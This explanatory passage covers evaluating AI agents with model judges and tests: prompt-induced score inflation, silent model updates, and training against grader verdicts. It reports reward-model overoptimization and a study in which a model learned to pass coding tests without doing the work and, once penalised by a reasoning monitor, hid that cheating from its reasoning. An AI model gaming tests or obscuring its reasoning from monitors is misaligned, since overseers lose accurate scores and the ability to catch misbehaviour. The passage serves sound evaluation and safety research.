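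A judge's scores can change while the outputs stay the same. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied only the example verdicts in a judge's prompt. When most of the examples were acceptances, the measured accuracy of the same answers rose by 26.8 points on one question-answering benchmark and 15.6 on another, but the judge's agreement with people did not improve. An equally strong tilt towards rejections had no such effect. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, though individual verdicts remained unreliable.

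A company that hosts a judge model may also update the model without changing the model's name. Norman and colleagues say this deserves a dedicated long-term study. Ballı used names that don't specify a version for two of the models in the study, and had to confirm that neither model had changed during the work.

Changes to the judge are the easiest to deal with, because the human labels remain valid. A team can run the new judge or prompt on the outputs people have already labelled and calculate new error rates the same day. It can also repeat this regularly in case the model's host has changed something. A new agent or task requires new labels, because the judge's error rates may be different on the new outputs. A test's specificity can also change, even though its code stays the same, because it depends on which wrong outputs the test is run on.

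### Training against the grader

Developers often use a grader's verdicts as the reward for training a model, which can make its measured accuracy outdated especially quickly. Suppose an agent is right half the time and the judge's original error rates apply, so that the reported rate is 60%. After training, the reported rate is 70%. Under the equation for the reported rate, the agent may now be right 66.7% of the time, or it may still be right half the time but make mistakes that the judge misses more often, with specificity down to 0.5. Training on the verdicts rewards both changes equally, and the score doesn't show which one occurred.

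Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton demonstrated the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a smaller reward model and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they optimised by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the large model's score followed

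$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The true gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and optimising further reduces it. Larger reward models, and ones with more training data, generally held up better.

Models can also learn to cheat on human-written tests. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI's Bowen Baker and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks graded by tests, and it learned to pass some tests without doing the work. A second model that read its written reasoning caught most of this cheating. But when the researchers included the second model's verdict in the reward and trained for long enough, the first model kept cheating and its reasoning no longer showed it.

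In both experiments, the researchers could see the problem because they had a measure that the training didn't reward. A team training on a judge's or a test's verdicts can get such a measure by having people label a random sample of outputs from each new version of the model and keeping those labels out of the reward.
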